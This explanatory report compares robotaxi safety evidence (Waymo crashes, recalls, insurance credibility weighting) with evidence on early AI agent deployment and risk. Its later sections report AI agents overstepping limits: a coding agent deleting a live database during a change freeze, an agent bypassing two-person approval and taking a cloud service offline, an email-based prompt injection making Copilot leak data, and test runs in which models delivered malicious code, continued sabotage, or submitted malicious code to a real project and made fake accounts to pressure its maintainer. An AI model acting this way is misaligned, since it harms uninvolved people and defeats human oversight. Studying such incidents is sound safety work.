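The streets that are hard for human drivers may also differ from those that are hard for robotaxis. Jiao, Baik and colleagues (2025) examined 496 crashes of autonomous vehicles in San Francisco in *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment*. Crashes in residential areas tended to be more severe than those in the busier, more varied city centre. This suggests that a quiet suburb is not necessarily an easy place to expand, but the study can't show where robotaxis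 are safest, because it had no mileage data and the automated system was off in 44 percent of the crashes.

### How an insurer might use the record

Jang's insurance model, published in June 2026, starts from a standard method called credibility theory. It mixes a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities, and the weight on the city's own rate is:

Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the number of miles driven in the city. K is a constant that is larger when crash counts fluctuate more within cities and smaller when the cities' underlying rates differ more. The remaining weight, 1 − Z, goes to the average.

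In Jang's data, K, the mileage at which a city's own record counts for half of its estimated crash rate, is about 56 million miles. Phoenix, with an estimated 47 million miles in the study period, has a weight of 0.46. The weight is 0.39 for San Francisco, 0.32 for Los Angeles and 0.12 for Austin, which has 7 million miles. The weighting lowers Austin's rate from 10.15 crashes per million miles to 6.12, close to the overall average of 5.59, and raises Phoenix's from 2.90 to 4.37.

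These rates are much higher than the injury rates because they include every crash that Waymo reported to NHTSA, most of them minor. They also seem to vary more between cities, which would weaken the case for carrying a single rate over to new ones. But Jang had to estimate each city's mileage between June 2025 and April 2026 from that city's share of all Waymo's driving up to the end of 2025, which gives Phoenix 40 percent of the miles and Austin 6 percent.

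Waymo's later totals imply that Phoenix had only about 26 percent of the four cities' driving in the first half of 2026, and Austin about 11 percent. With those shares, the crash rates would range from about 4.5 to 7.0 instead of 2.9 to 10.2, so much of the apparent difference between the cities may come from the mileage estimate.

### Learning which cities are alike

The standard formula treats every other city as equally informative. Jang's model is meant to improve on this by learning which cities resemble each other. It divides seven cities into 5,239 hexagons, each about 460 metres across, and describes each one by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past fatal crashes. A small neural network then learns to place hexagons close together if human drivers have similar crash rates in them. The model averages the positions of each city's hexagons to get a position for the city,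 then converts the distance between two cities' positions into a similarity score of up to 1.

Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, so a forecast for Boston relies heavily on San Francisco's record. Miami is also closest to San Francisco, while Denver is closest to Austin and Phoenix. The model's middle forecasts, with 95 percent ranges, are:

- **Boston:** 1.18 crashes per million miles (0.14 to 8.3)
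- **Denver:** 0.98 (0.20 to 3.9)
- **Miami:** 0.68 (0.05 to 11.3)

The ranges are so wide that an insurer could justify almost any price. Data from a little local driving would narrow them. If Miami had no crashes in its first million miles, its middle forecast would fall to 0.30, and three crashes would raise it to 2.13.

The middle forecasts are probably too low as well, since Waymo's cars averaged 5.59 crashes per million miles in the four existing cities. The formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. Jang estimates that this effect multiplies the crash rate by about six for the version that accounts for about 99 percent of the crash records.

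Denver shows what such a model can miss. It has the narrowest range of the three because its roads resemble those of cities where Waymo has driven a lot. However, the model includes rain and fog but not snow, which is common in Denver and almost absent from Austin and Phoenix. In the previous section's terms, the early sites lack overlap with Denver in winter. Waymo now offers rides in Denver but hasn't published a crash rate for it.

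To test whether the similarity scores helped, Jang fitted the model to three of the four cities and predicted crashes in the fourth. Predictions were poor when the model used a single crash rate for all cities and much better when it allowed rates to differ, but adding the similarity scores brought no clear further improvement.

Four cities are too few to settle the question. A similarity measure that is useful in general can still fail on these four, and more miles driven there would help little. Jang simulated extra cities in which the similarity scores did predict risk. The test needed about twelve cities to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the learned scores beat a simpler measure of similarity.

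Waymo already operates in 15 cities, according to Paoletto, but its safety page gives mileage for only five, so the shortage is partly one of published data. Having data from twelve cities would also resolve less than it seems to, because the simulation assumes that the learned scores are correct. Jang warns that a model trained on human crashes may miss dangers specific to automated cars, such as construction zones. Construction zones turned out to be a serious problem for Waymo in 2026.

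### Floods and new places

Waymo's failures in floodwater are the recent ones most strongly connected with new places. Waymo began serving a 60-square-mile area of San Antonio in February 2026. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that floodwater stranded a Waymo car there in April before another ended up in the creek on the 20th.

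The second car, on a road with a 40 mph limit, had detected the water and slowed down, but then kept going. NHTSA's recall filing describes the same fault in the company's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so the recall covered the whole fleet, not just the cars in San Antonio. Cars in Phoenix had the fault too but, as in the storm example in the previous section, it had fewer chances to appear there.

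After the Atlanta flood in May, Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* reported that the company still had no permanent fix. The pause included Austin even though Waymo had already driven more than 10 million driverless miles there by the end of 2025.

### School buses and new software

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, two of its newer cities. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* links the fault to software that Waymo released from 20 August 2025 and replaced on 5 November. The expansion is probably not the cause, since school buses also run in Phoenix, one of Waymo's older cities. In the first incident the report lists, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop sign.

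A longer record in Phoenix before August would not have revealed a fault introduced by later software. Relying on the old record means assuming that new releases are at least as safe as earlier ones, wherever the cars drive. Waymo tests each release before using it, but its published crash rates combine all releases, partly because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes to analyse.

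### Freeways and new kinds of road

The freeway failures happened largely in places Waymo knew well. On 18 May 2026, its cars drove into freeway construction zones in California, and the company suspended freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that some had driven past ramp closure signs.

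Waymo later resumed freeway rides, and the problem returned. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It continued testing on freeways with people at the wheel.

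On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and one for problems with manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). In the second case, cars did not stay stopped when police used hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

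Waymo's published record and the IIHS study compare robotaxis with human drivers only on ordinary streets, and Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a separate comparison. Both are therefore less useful for predicting safety on a San Francisco freeway than on an ordinary street in Atlanta, even though the San Francisco Bay Area accounts for nearly a third of the driverless miles in Waymo's record.

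Waymo said the November incidents on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions. If so, they would not have raised its crash rate, even though people were working in the closed lanes. A robotaxi company can have an excellent crash record while its cars repeatedly do something dangerous, as long as it hasn't yet caused a crash.

### More miles, more surprises

Even if Waymo had stayed in its first cities and its risk per mile had not changed, some new failures would have appeared as it drove more miles. Suppose a fault occurs on average once every 20 million miles. Waymo drove about 9 million driverless miles in 2023, so it would probably not have seen the fault that year. The fault would be expected to occur twice in the 40 million miles it drove in 2024, and at least four times in the more than 90 million it drove in the first half of 2026.

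Waymo has also had unexpected problems in Phoenix. In February 2024, more than three years after its public service opened there, it recalled 444 vehicles because two of its cars had separately hit the same badly towed vehicle, a situation few people would have thought to test for.

The causes also overlap. Floods became a problem through new cities and heavy rain, but a larger fleet also gave the cars more chances to meet a flooded road. Separating the causes properly would require knowing how many flooded roads, school buses and construction zones the cars encountered in each city with each version of the software, and Waymo doesn't publish those figures. The available evidence still suggests that not every failure should be treated as evidence about new cities. The flood failures fit expansion to new cities well, but the school bus failures fit a software change better, and the freeway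 incidents followed from a new kind of road.

### When one fix reaches every car

Supporters of robotaxis can reply that a fault found in one city can be fixed in all of them. When one human driver learns to avoid flooded roads, other drivers are no less likely to drive into them, but a software company can correct its whole fleet, so a failure in San Antonio could make cars in Houston safer.

Waymo has already fixed at least one safety problem by updating its software. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating collisions between Waymo's cars and gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles a year later, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* shows that the recall covered software versions earlier than the one released on 7 November 2024. Waymo had replaced the faulty version about six months before filing the recall.

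Waymo's cars also seem to have improved as the service has grown. In its first 71.1 million driverless miles, Waymo had 34 crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, or 0.48 per million miles. Its latest totals imply a rate of about 0.22 over the following 200 million miles. Airbag crash rates are similar in all five cities, so a shift towards easier cities can't explain much of the fall. Changes in which crashes Waymo counts might explain some of it.

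Injury crashes don't show the same improvement. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.1 million miles. The latest rate is 0.67. But the earlier rate is based on only about three crashes, so it is too uncertain to show that the cars have become worse.

The reply is weaker for the faults that mattered most in 2026, because a company can quickly send an update to every car, but finding one that works can take much longer. Waymo's first flood update didn't prevent the Atlanta incident, and its cars entered closed freeway lanes again about five months after the June recall.

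Shared software spreads mistakes as well as corrections. A software release introduced the school bus fault, and a bad release can affect thousands of cars across every city before anyone notices. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they rarely all start making the same new mistake at once.

Waymo also can't fix a fault until somebody discovers it. San Antonio's experience may protect the next rainy city. But the first city with a hazard that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered will lack that protection, as San Antonio did, even if their record on ordinary streets holds up there as well as it has in the first five cities.

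## Where are AI agents being deployed first?

Early deployment of AI agents varies mostly by kind of work, employer and user group, because a company can offer the same agent in many countries at once. In 2026, most recorded agent activity was in software development. Staff at OpenAI, which makes a widely used agent, relied on it far more than the company's customers did. Location matters mainly where the work needs official permission or where a developer withholds a product from some places.

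The same AI agent can perform very differently from one employer to the next. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had an agent run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, but after Anthropic improved the models and the oversight tools, the agent did much better in the company's own offices. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This comparison covers only two workplaces, and the journalists had good reason to test what they could persuade the agent to do.

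### Which kinds of work

Agents act through tools, such as programs that let them edit files, control a browser or send a payment. Many developers publish these tools using a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools, and packages mainly for such work accounted for 90 percent of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together made up 18 percent of the tools but only about 5 percent of downloads.

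Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a programmer may install a tool and never run it, and someone who switches on a ready-made connection in a chatbot downloads nothing. Stein also checked a platform that counts the use of tools on remote servers, and IT accounted for 80 percent of that use.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzes a sample of nearly a million actions by software that customers had built on Claude. Software engineering made up almost half of the actions, while customer service, sales, finance and online shopping each made up a few percent at most. The sample covers only one company's models, and counting actions gives more weight to jobs with many steps. An agent that edits a file 200 times counts 40 times as much as one that settles an insurance claim in five steps.

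Agents have been deployed in many industries, although they take most of their actions in one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on a survey with 306 valid responses and on 20 case studies, which include insurance claims, customer care and human resources. Stein reports that, of the 69 answers about fields of use, 48 percent named technology, 44 percent finance and banking, 42 percent corporate services and 17 percent legal compliance, with some overlap. A bank regulator can't learn from counts of deployments or actions how many payments or loan decisions agents have handled, which is the exposure that matters for a bank.

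Developers advertise 12 of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* for research and summarising information, 11 for automating business processes such as sales and customer support, and 7 for operating websites, for example to fill in forms or make bookings. The index doesn't track how customers use these products. It also leaves out agents that companies use only internally and those built for a single field such as legal analysis, so it can't show how far specialised agents have spread.

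Coding agents are also moving into other work. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20 percent. The fastest-growing groups of users outside software were managers, salespeople and lawyers. Anthropic inferred people's occupations from their sessions, which it could do in about 70 percent of cases. It left out agents that run without anyone at the keyboard, which are probably among the most autonomous.

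Another approach is to look at the instructions people write for their agents. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) matches instruction files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to the tasks of different occupations. This can reveal uses that no single AI company's data would include, but only if someone shared the instructions. A hospital or bank would probably keep its own private.

### Which employers and users

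*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, compared three groups of people with access to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. It measured how many active users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and how much of the text and code generated by the two products came from Codex.

| June 2026 | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output |
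|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1 percent | 16.5 percent |
| People with business accounts | 17.3 percent | 63.3 percent |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8 percent |

Johnston and colleagues argue that if the model's ability were all that mattered, people would use it in similar ways wherever it was available. They attribute the differences partly to whether an organisation gives the agent access to its files, trains its staff and has a way to review the results. That is plausible, but the groups also differ in other ways. Many people with personal accounts use ChatGPT for recipes or homework and don't need an agent. OpenAI's staff have no limits on their use, know the product unusually well and can ask its developers for help.

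The figures also depend on how one distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. About 22 percent of ChatGPT exchanges used at least one external tool, so counting only Codex misses some agent use. OpenAI (2026) excludes Codex from its regular ChatGPT statistics, so those statistics miss much of the technical work that people have moved to agents.

Even outside AI companies, early users are an unusual group. In a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, Anthropic (2026) found that roughly 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. But the mix is changing quickly. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than five million weekly users. About 20 percent were office workers and other professionals outside software, a group that was growing more than three times as fast as developers.

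### Which countries

Stein estimates that the United States accounts for about half of the downloads of tools that let agents take actions, western Europe for about 20 percent and China for about 5 percent. Elsewhere, the same paper gives 57 percent for the United States and 11 percent for China. The estimates come from only 528 packages in one registry, whose users are mostly in the West.

The figures also locate each download by the internet address that requested it, which may belong to a rented server in another country. Singapore, with about six million people, had the same 5 percent share of downloads as China. Singapore's many data centres may explain part of this, and Stein's data exclude downloads from the local copies of the registry that Chinese programmers often use.

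The United States also accounts for 47 percent of the use of OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many companies' models, but only 26 percent of conversations on Claude's own website. Agents may therefore be more concentrated in the United States than chatbots are, although the two services have different customers.

OpenAI has released some regional figures. It says India is among the top five countries for Codex adoption, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Codex Sees Rapid Growth in India* (2026). webindia123's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026) reports that agents produce more than half of the output on OpenAI's business platforms in the European Union. But OpenAI also says Europe trails other markets (Hale, *The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic*, 2026). OpenAI sells the product, so it has an interest in telling governments that they are ahead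 or falling behind.

Countries differ more in how much people use AI than in what they use it for. In 2025, Anthropic found that software engineering was the leading use of Claude in almost every country and US state. This finding covers all use, not just agents, but it suggests that the kind of work is a better predictor of where agents are first deployed than the country is.

### Where territory still matters

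Some work needs a licence from a particular government, which is why AI prescribing began in one state, Utah. Stein found published tools that help with medical images but none that authorise prescriptions, though private systems might do more.

Payments by agents also depend on the country, because each country licenses its own banks and brokers. The number of public packages that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Some are downloaded mostly in one country. For example, more than 80 percent of the recorded downloads of one popular financial trading tool came from Cyprus, where many online brokers are based.

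Developers also withhold products from whole regions. ChatGPT and Claude's website are not available in China, so data from American companies include little about agents there. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, to some customers in the United States. A month later it extended the service to most countries where ChatGPT was available, but not to the European Union, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. OpenAI said only that it was still working on access there.

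In June 2024 Apple announced a similar delay, holding back Apple Intelligence in the European Union because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology platforms. The product was mostly a set of writing and summarising features, not a full agent. Apple argued that the law's requirement to work with other companies' products could force it to weaken privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, saw the decision as a sign that Apple wanted to avoid competition.

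The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch. Europeans could use them sooner on Macs, whose operating system was not covered by the law's special obligations. This supports Apple's claim that the law affected its decision, though not necessarily its claim about security. It also shows that a law can delay AI features without being about AI.

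### Official trials

Governments have set up several schemes for testing AI under supervision. They differ in who can take part and in whether they relax any rules.

| Scheme | Who may enter or use it | What it relaxes | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's sandbox with Google, from August 2025 | Google and three public agencies | No rule mentioned in the published summary | A summary and a full report, in May 2026 |
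| Singapore's framework for agents, January 2026 | Any organisation | Nothing, as it is voluntary guidance | The guidance itself |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Developers that a national authority accepts, with priority for small firms | Fines under the Act, if participants follow the agreed plan in good faith | Summaries of annual reports; a firm's final report only if it and the authority agree |
| Utah's AI office | Companies that sign an agreement with the state | Enforcement of named state rules | Agreements and some results |
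| Texas's sandbox, from January 2026 | Companies that a state department approves | Some state licences and other rules, for up to 36 months | An annual report to the legislature |

Singapore's trial with Google lasted about four months and tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026), the participants chose three uses with different levels of risk:

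- **Checking government websites.** The agent correctly found faults that testers had planted, such as inactive pages and filler text.
- **Testing chatbots for safety.** The agent could run large numbers of tests in several languages, though not without errors.
- **Applying for social assistance.** The agent could guide applicants or social workers through complicated forms.

The summary omits error rates and the number of people or cases in the trial. Finding planted faults is also easier to score than helping someone claim a benefit, where a mistake could cost a family money. The agencies identified several risks, including hidden instructions on a web page that make an agent do something its user did not ask for. They recommended requiring approval before higher-risk actions and checking afterwards only where someone can undo the result.

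Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026) that the government tested agents on its own work because it would otherwise have little credibility in regulating them. She also called government a high-risk setting, because people may act on wrong information about their health or benefits. Drone and robotaxi companies mostly looked for an easy place to start, whereas Singapore included a fairly difficult one, under close supervision.

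Singapore released its framework for agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) said it appeared to be the only formal framework dedicated to agents at the time. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access before they deploy it, make named people responsible for it, build in technical controls and tell users what they need to know. The framework is voluntary, and Teo described it as a document the government would keep revising.

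In the pilot for another Singaporean scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, outside specialists tested AI applications from 17 organisations in nine countries. One chatbot handled questions safely in English but leaked confidential information when a tester wrote in Mandarin, according to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*. A long safety record at a site with English-speaking customers would not have revealed that fault before the chatbot was moved to a site with Mandarin speakers, just as the robotaxis' record in dry weather did not reveal their trouble with floods.

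The European Union's AI Act originally gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running. The amendments of 2026 appear to have extended the deadline to August 2027. A company in a sandbox still has to work towards meeting the Act's requirements, and it remains liable if it harms someone. Spain started early with a pilot, and its AI agency published guidance based on it in December 2025.

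These sandboxes are most useful to makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, because the classification depends largely on intended use. This makes a general-purpose agent hard to classify, since the same agent might write code and sort job applications. The main duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, so companies have less reason to enter a sandbox soon.

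The American state schemes cover AI in general, but in July 2025 Delaware's governor signed a resolution asking the state's AI commission to help design a sandbox specifically for agents. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, including the developers of 13 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, but a company can incorporate there without deploying anything in the state.

### Rules, demand and infrastructure

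A robotaxi mainly needs suitable roads and weather, while an AI agent needs digital records, software to access them, and an easy way for someone to check its work. Programming offers all three. The code is already on a computer, automatic tests can show whether it works, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version if it doesn't. Johnston and colleagues describe software as a field where AI's results are comparatively easy to verify. Developers can also use automatic tests to score a model's attempts during training, which helps explain why agents became good at programming early.

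Agents face worse conditions in many other kinds of work. The Singapore trial found that most digital services are designed for human users, including the systems that check identity and grant access. Its agents read the screen from screenshots, and the agencies suggested adding other methods for pages dense with information. A shared standard for tools removes some of these obstacles, and 20 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index support one such standard, the Model Context Protocol. It can't help with records that exist only on paper, or with advice whose quality nobody can judge for months.

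Demand explains less about where agents are deployed first, because insurers and welfare offices also have plenty of work they would like to automate. Programmers had one advantage, because the people building agents were programmers themselves and could be their own first customers. But even they took some time to adopt agents. Until August 2025, Codex accounted for less than a tenth of the average OpenAI worker's AI use, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The company says Codex use grew as the models and the product improved.

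Regulation affects what agents may do in an industry more than whether they appear there. Nobody needs a licence to write software, and heavy regulation hasn't kept agents out of finance. Stein found more tools for taking actions in high-stakes financial jobs than the pattern across other occupations would predict. Stein also found a trend towards tools for cryptocurrency payments, which are less closely regulated and harder to refund. Developers may find cryptocurrency easier to connect to because they don't need a bank's cooperation. But companies could also be changing the type of payment to avoid stricter rules, a form of regulatory arbitrage for which Uber had to move its cars to another state.

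These causes are hard to separate because programming combines light rules, good digital records and eager users. OpenAI's departments provide a rough comparison because they share an employer and tools. Engineers were doing most of their AI work with Codex by December 2025, while the legal, finance and recruiting departments reached that point around April 2026. The kind of work clearly affected the order, but the delay was only about four months in a company that had removed most other obstacles. A law firm could buy the same agent on the same day and take much longer to give it access to case files and decide who checks its work.

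## What can early use of AI agents show about their risks?

Early use of AI agents is good evidence about common mistakes that users notice and can correct. It is weaker evidence about how the same agents will perform when people check their work less carefully. It provides very little evidence about rare failures or failures that only a more capable model could cause.

### Errors that nobody catches

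A safety record from early settings applies to a later one only if the early settings include the conditions found later and don't differ from it in unmeasured ways that change the risk. For agents, one of those conditions is who uses them. Many early users are programmers, who can read the code an agent writes, restore an earlier version and stop the agent halfway through. A clerk whose agent pays invoices may not be able to check its work, undo it or interrupt it.

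Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes an error in 5 percent of tasks, or 50 errors in 1,000 tasks. A team of programmers catches 90 percent of them, which leaves 5. An accounts office catches 30 percent, which leaves 35. The office has seven times as many uncaught errors, although the agent is equally accurate in both places. To leave the office with only 5 uncaught errors, the developer would have to cut the agent's error rate to about 0.7 percent.

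The harm also depends on whether people can undo an error once they find it. If the programmers can reverse four in five of the errors they missed, one remains. If the office can reverse only one in five, because the money is gone, 28 remain.

Anyone who knew how often users catch errors in each setting could adjust for the difference. But this difference usually goes unmeasured, because an error the user missed can look just like a correct action in a log of the agent's actions.

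Early records also contain few irreversible actions, the kind that matter most in some other work. In its February 2026 study of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. That low share is reassuring about how people were using agents at the time, but about 8,000 irreversible actions of every kind are a small sample for predicting how agents would perform in a job made up mostly of such actions.

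### How closely users watch

Catch rates can change as people get used to an agent. Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the setting. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work that follows one instruction.)

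Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed a problem, and the study couldn't count errors that nobody noticed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which less expert users might be unable to do. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who found that the agent worked well enough to keep using.

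People supervised complex tasks less than simple ones. Humans had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Claude itself classified these records, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer has someone check the results later.

Programmers may be less unusual than the invented example suggests. In its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, that users had got what they wanted. Among sessions that produced code, 34 percent of those by people in software jobs were verified successes, compared with 29 percent of those by everyone else.

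Knowledge of the task mattered more. Across all sessions, novices at the task reached verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate expertise. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices succeeded 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent. An accountant who knows how the books should balance may therefore judge an agent's work fairly well without being able to program.

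Successful work can still be unsafe, though, because code can pass its tests and contain a fault that appears months later. The expertise ratings also came from the same transcripts as the outcomes. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so some users may have been rated as novices because their sessions went badly.

Neither study randomly assigned people to different settings. Anthropic's trial of a vending-machine agent in two workplaces comes closer to a field trial, but a proper one would randomly assign groups to different approval rules, give them similar tasks, and count the errors each group missed.

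### What incident collections contain

Public collections of incidents show what happens when nobody stops an agent in time. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, and the company's founder learned of it only afterwards. The same year, Amazon's Kiro agent, which was supposed to fix a bug, used an engineer's access rights to make a change without the required approval from two people. The agent took one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, cutting off people who had never used the agent.

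*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents and identifies 12 types of failure. It compares cases in which a user took part in every step with cases in which the agent mostly worked alone. All 12 types occurred in both groups, so keeping a person involved did not rule any of them out. But the setting affected what people could see, stop or undo. The study concludes that the same model doing the same task can fail differently depending on how an organisation has set it up.

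The collection is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 database records that their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in all. The collection probably misses even more failures because nobody reports them. If a programmer spots a bad change and reverses it, for example, there is no news story to add to a database.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, assembled 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 2026:

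| How the event came to light | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that someone reported to the developer | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Among registry records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54 percent of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8 percent of those about systems that needed a person's approval. This difference doesn't establish that autonomy causes harm, because almost all the records in the second group were reported weaknesses or research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm whatever the level of autonomy. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates, because it doesn't show how many agents were running without incident.

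### Four differences from robotaxis

AI agents have no agreed unit of exposure comparable to the miles that robotaxi companies can count. Developers don't even agree on what an agent is. Anthropic can count individual actions by its customers' agents but can't reliably tell which actions belong to the same job.

The share of agent activity that is irreversible can differ considerably depending on whether it is measured by action or by job. A typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions. If 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible and they occurred at random, about 27 percent of jobs of that length would include at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so the true share would be lower, but calculating it requires linking actions into jobs.

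Agents also lack a settled human benchmark. Police record many crashes by human drivers, but few employers publish how often their staff delete the wrong file or pay the wrong supplier. An insurer that audits a sample of its claims could build a benchmark from its own records. For other work, it isn't clear what to compare the agent with. One of Anthropic's examples is a lawyer who uses Claude to write a script that flags missing clauses in a folder of contracts. The script could make more errors than a careful junior lawyer and still be better than having nobody read the contracts.

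Safety records go out of date quickly because models change often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put eight of them through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Its successor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent.

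Models from one company can also differ without any steady trend. In tests published in April 2026, AISI measured how often Anthropic's models actively continued an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview did so in 7 percent of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 in none.

Another difference is that thieves can learn to fool AI agents, whereas floods don't get better at stranding robotaxis. Thieves also have more reason to try once agents handle money, passwords or trade secrets. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the message. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to customers in that case.

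An AI agent's failure rate in ordinary early use is a poor guide to its failure rate under attack. Few people have a reason to attack agents with nothing worth stealing, and attackers can try many versions of a trick, then reuse the one that works wherever the same agent runs. Tests with planted attacks help, but a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to new defences as a real attacker would. These tests also leave out failures that happen without an attacker. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely cited test of this kind, involve an attacker, whereas nearly a fifth of the events in the registry don't.

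### One model in many places

A flawed model can fail in many places at once. Suppose 1,000 firms use agents, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms will have one each year. There is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the first 50 firms will have a failure in the first year, which would give the other firms some warning.

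Now suppose all the firms use the same model and any serious failure comes from a fault they share. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year all 1,000 firms fail together. The average is still ten failures a year. But the first 50 firms have only a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure in the first year, and if they do, the other 950 have it too.

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, because firms give them different permissions and some would stop them in time. Robotaxis also share software, but Waymo has only a few thousand cars, while a popular agent has millions of users.

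### A test that reached a real software project

AISI designed its 100 exercises after one of its own tests affected uninvolved people. In July 2026, it was testing whether Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, could complete a standard security challenge by retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit the model's use for hacking were off.

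AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, according to AISI, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. AISI discovered the problem when its security team noticed unusual data transfers.

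A model's answers about what would be harmful are a poor substitute for observing what it does. When AISI replayed the scenario in a simulation, Mythos 5 often attacked even though, when asked separately, it answered that attacking would harm a real person. It also attacked in some replays where Järviniemi and colleagues had told it explicitly that the maintainer was real and that it should not attack. Every other model they tested, except Claude Opus 5.5, also sometimes attacked after acknowledging the harm.

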